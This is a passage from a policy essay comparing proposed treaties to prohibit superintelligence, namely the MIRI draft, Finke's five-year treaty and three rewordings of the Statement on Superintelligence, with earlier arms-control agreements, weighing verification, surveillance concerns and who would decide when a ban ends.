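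The MIRI draft therefore restricts research too, which takes it further than any of the weapons treaties. In 1920 the League's advisers dismissed a ban on laboratory research into gas as out of the question. Governments would check compliance with the MIRI draft by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, and members could impose sanctions or take stronger measures to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

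Weiss-Blatt objects that such proposals amount to mass surveillance of researchers. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central chip sites and the tracking of researchers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

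That reply will persuade only people who already expect companies to build a controllable superintelligence. The objection is serious, because an AI inspector might have to ask scientists about their ideas, while a chemical inspector checks a factory. "Mass surveillance" is probably too strong a term if there are only tens of thousands of researchers, but that number would grow if ordinary computers became powerful enough.

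The draft also has a weakness that its sponsors acknowledge. It was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. That automation was no longer distant by July 2026, when employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated research. A treaty negotiated now would need stricter rules on how people use existing models, and probably lower limits on training.

### Who decides when the ban ends

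Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces practical questions that Dean Ball, who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, has put to people who want a pause. If the United States and China agreed to pause, what would they have to achieve before starting again, who would judge whether they had achieved it, and what would happen if they disagreed? Ball also asks whether the United States would have to stop its investors from funding laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to take away its AI researchers' passports.

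Older treaties do little to answer Ball's first questions. Finke examined eight agreements on arms and the environment and found that none specified what would count as achieving its purpose. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave. This matters less for a ban on nerve gas, because hardly anyone hopes to make nerve gas safe and then resume production. But many supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to lift it one day.

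The Statement's first condition, broad scientific agreement, would be hard to apply. Finke points out that governments would first have to choose a question for the experts. A panel that judged only the risk of extinction might approve a system that still threatened mass unemployment. Companies would also work hard to meet the literal terms of any condition, while people who wanted the ban to continue could try to keep it from being met. For example, if governments agreed to lift the limits after a period without accidents, somebody could deliberately cause one.

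Finke proposes a five-year treaty. A new international body would use that time to work out what safe development requires, and the members would have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period would give members a chance to respond if a country outside the treaty began building one.

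Finke's plan and the MIRI draft differ most in what happens when the main powers disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both approve any lasting change, so a deadlock leaves the limits in place. Under Finke's plan, the treaty would apparently lapse unless its members agreed to continue. Campaigners who think superintelligence could kill everyone will prefer the MIRI rule, since restarting too early would do more harm than waiting too long. Governments may insist on something closer to Finke's, because few would give a rival an indefinite veto over their main new technology.

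Some critics worry more about a ban that never ends. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoriums on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and those that became permanent law. Barnett thinks an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good and would much prefer a brief one. Finke's time limit partly answers this concern. But companies would know when the treaty expired and could stockpile chips and ideas until then.

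Ball's questions about investors and passports are harder to answer without broad treaty membership. The more countries that join, the fewer places there are for money and researchers to go. A treaty between the United States and China alone would either fail to stop much of this movement or require the kind of controls on people that Ball fears.

### One sentence rewritten three ways

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The older campaigns suggest three other ways to word the demand.

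| Pattern | How the demand might read |
|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | The United States and China should agree to a mutual and verified halt to training AI systems more capable than today's. |
| Landmine treaty | No state may ever develop, acquire, use or transfer superintelligence, or help anyone else to do so. |
| Chemical weapons treaty | No state may develop superintelligence. Large-scale AI training counts as developing it unless the training has a permitted purpose, and its methods and scale fit that purpose. |

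The freeze version names the two governments that have to act, and it sets the limit at today's level of capability, which people can see for themselves, instead of at an imaginary machine. It would probably work best on a ballot paper. But it would stop the next generation of ordinary products, so it would lose signatories such as Stuart Russell, who did not regard the Statement as a moratorium in the usual sense. It would also need a way to measure whether a system is "more capable than today's", a problem the 2023 pause letter never solved. Opponents could also amend it as Congress amended the nuclear freeze, for instance by letting the United States finish the models it had already planned.

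Under the landmine version, nobody would have to judge scientific agreement, because no amount of it would lift the ban. No government could exempt its own superintelligence by calling it purely defensive. Dozens of states could sign immediately, but most of them have nothing to give up, so the result might resemble the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. The ban would also drive away people who signed the Statement in the hope that superintelligence will one day be safe. The dispute over definitions would matter even more, because the whole ban would depend on what counts as "superintelligence."

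The chemical weapons version explicitly protects lawful AI and covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors could also compare a company's computing use with its stated purpose, and the company would have to explain any large excess. But this version would make a poor rally slogan, and it needs an international agency to decide what is permitted. Purpose is also a poor test because a well-meaning company could create superintelligence by accident. The MIRI draft deals with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended.

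The original sentence probably attracts more signatures than any of these versions because it leaves the difficult choices open. For a treaty, the chemical weapons pattern is the most promising of the three. The landmine pattern is the least promising because it depends on momentum among states that do not train frontier models. The most useful feature to borrow from the freeze is its demand that both sides stop. If the Statement asked for a prohibition "in every country", it would lose few supporters, and opponents would find it harder to say that America would be the only country to stop.
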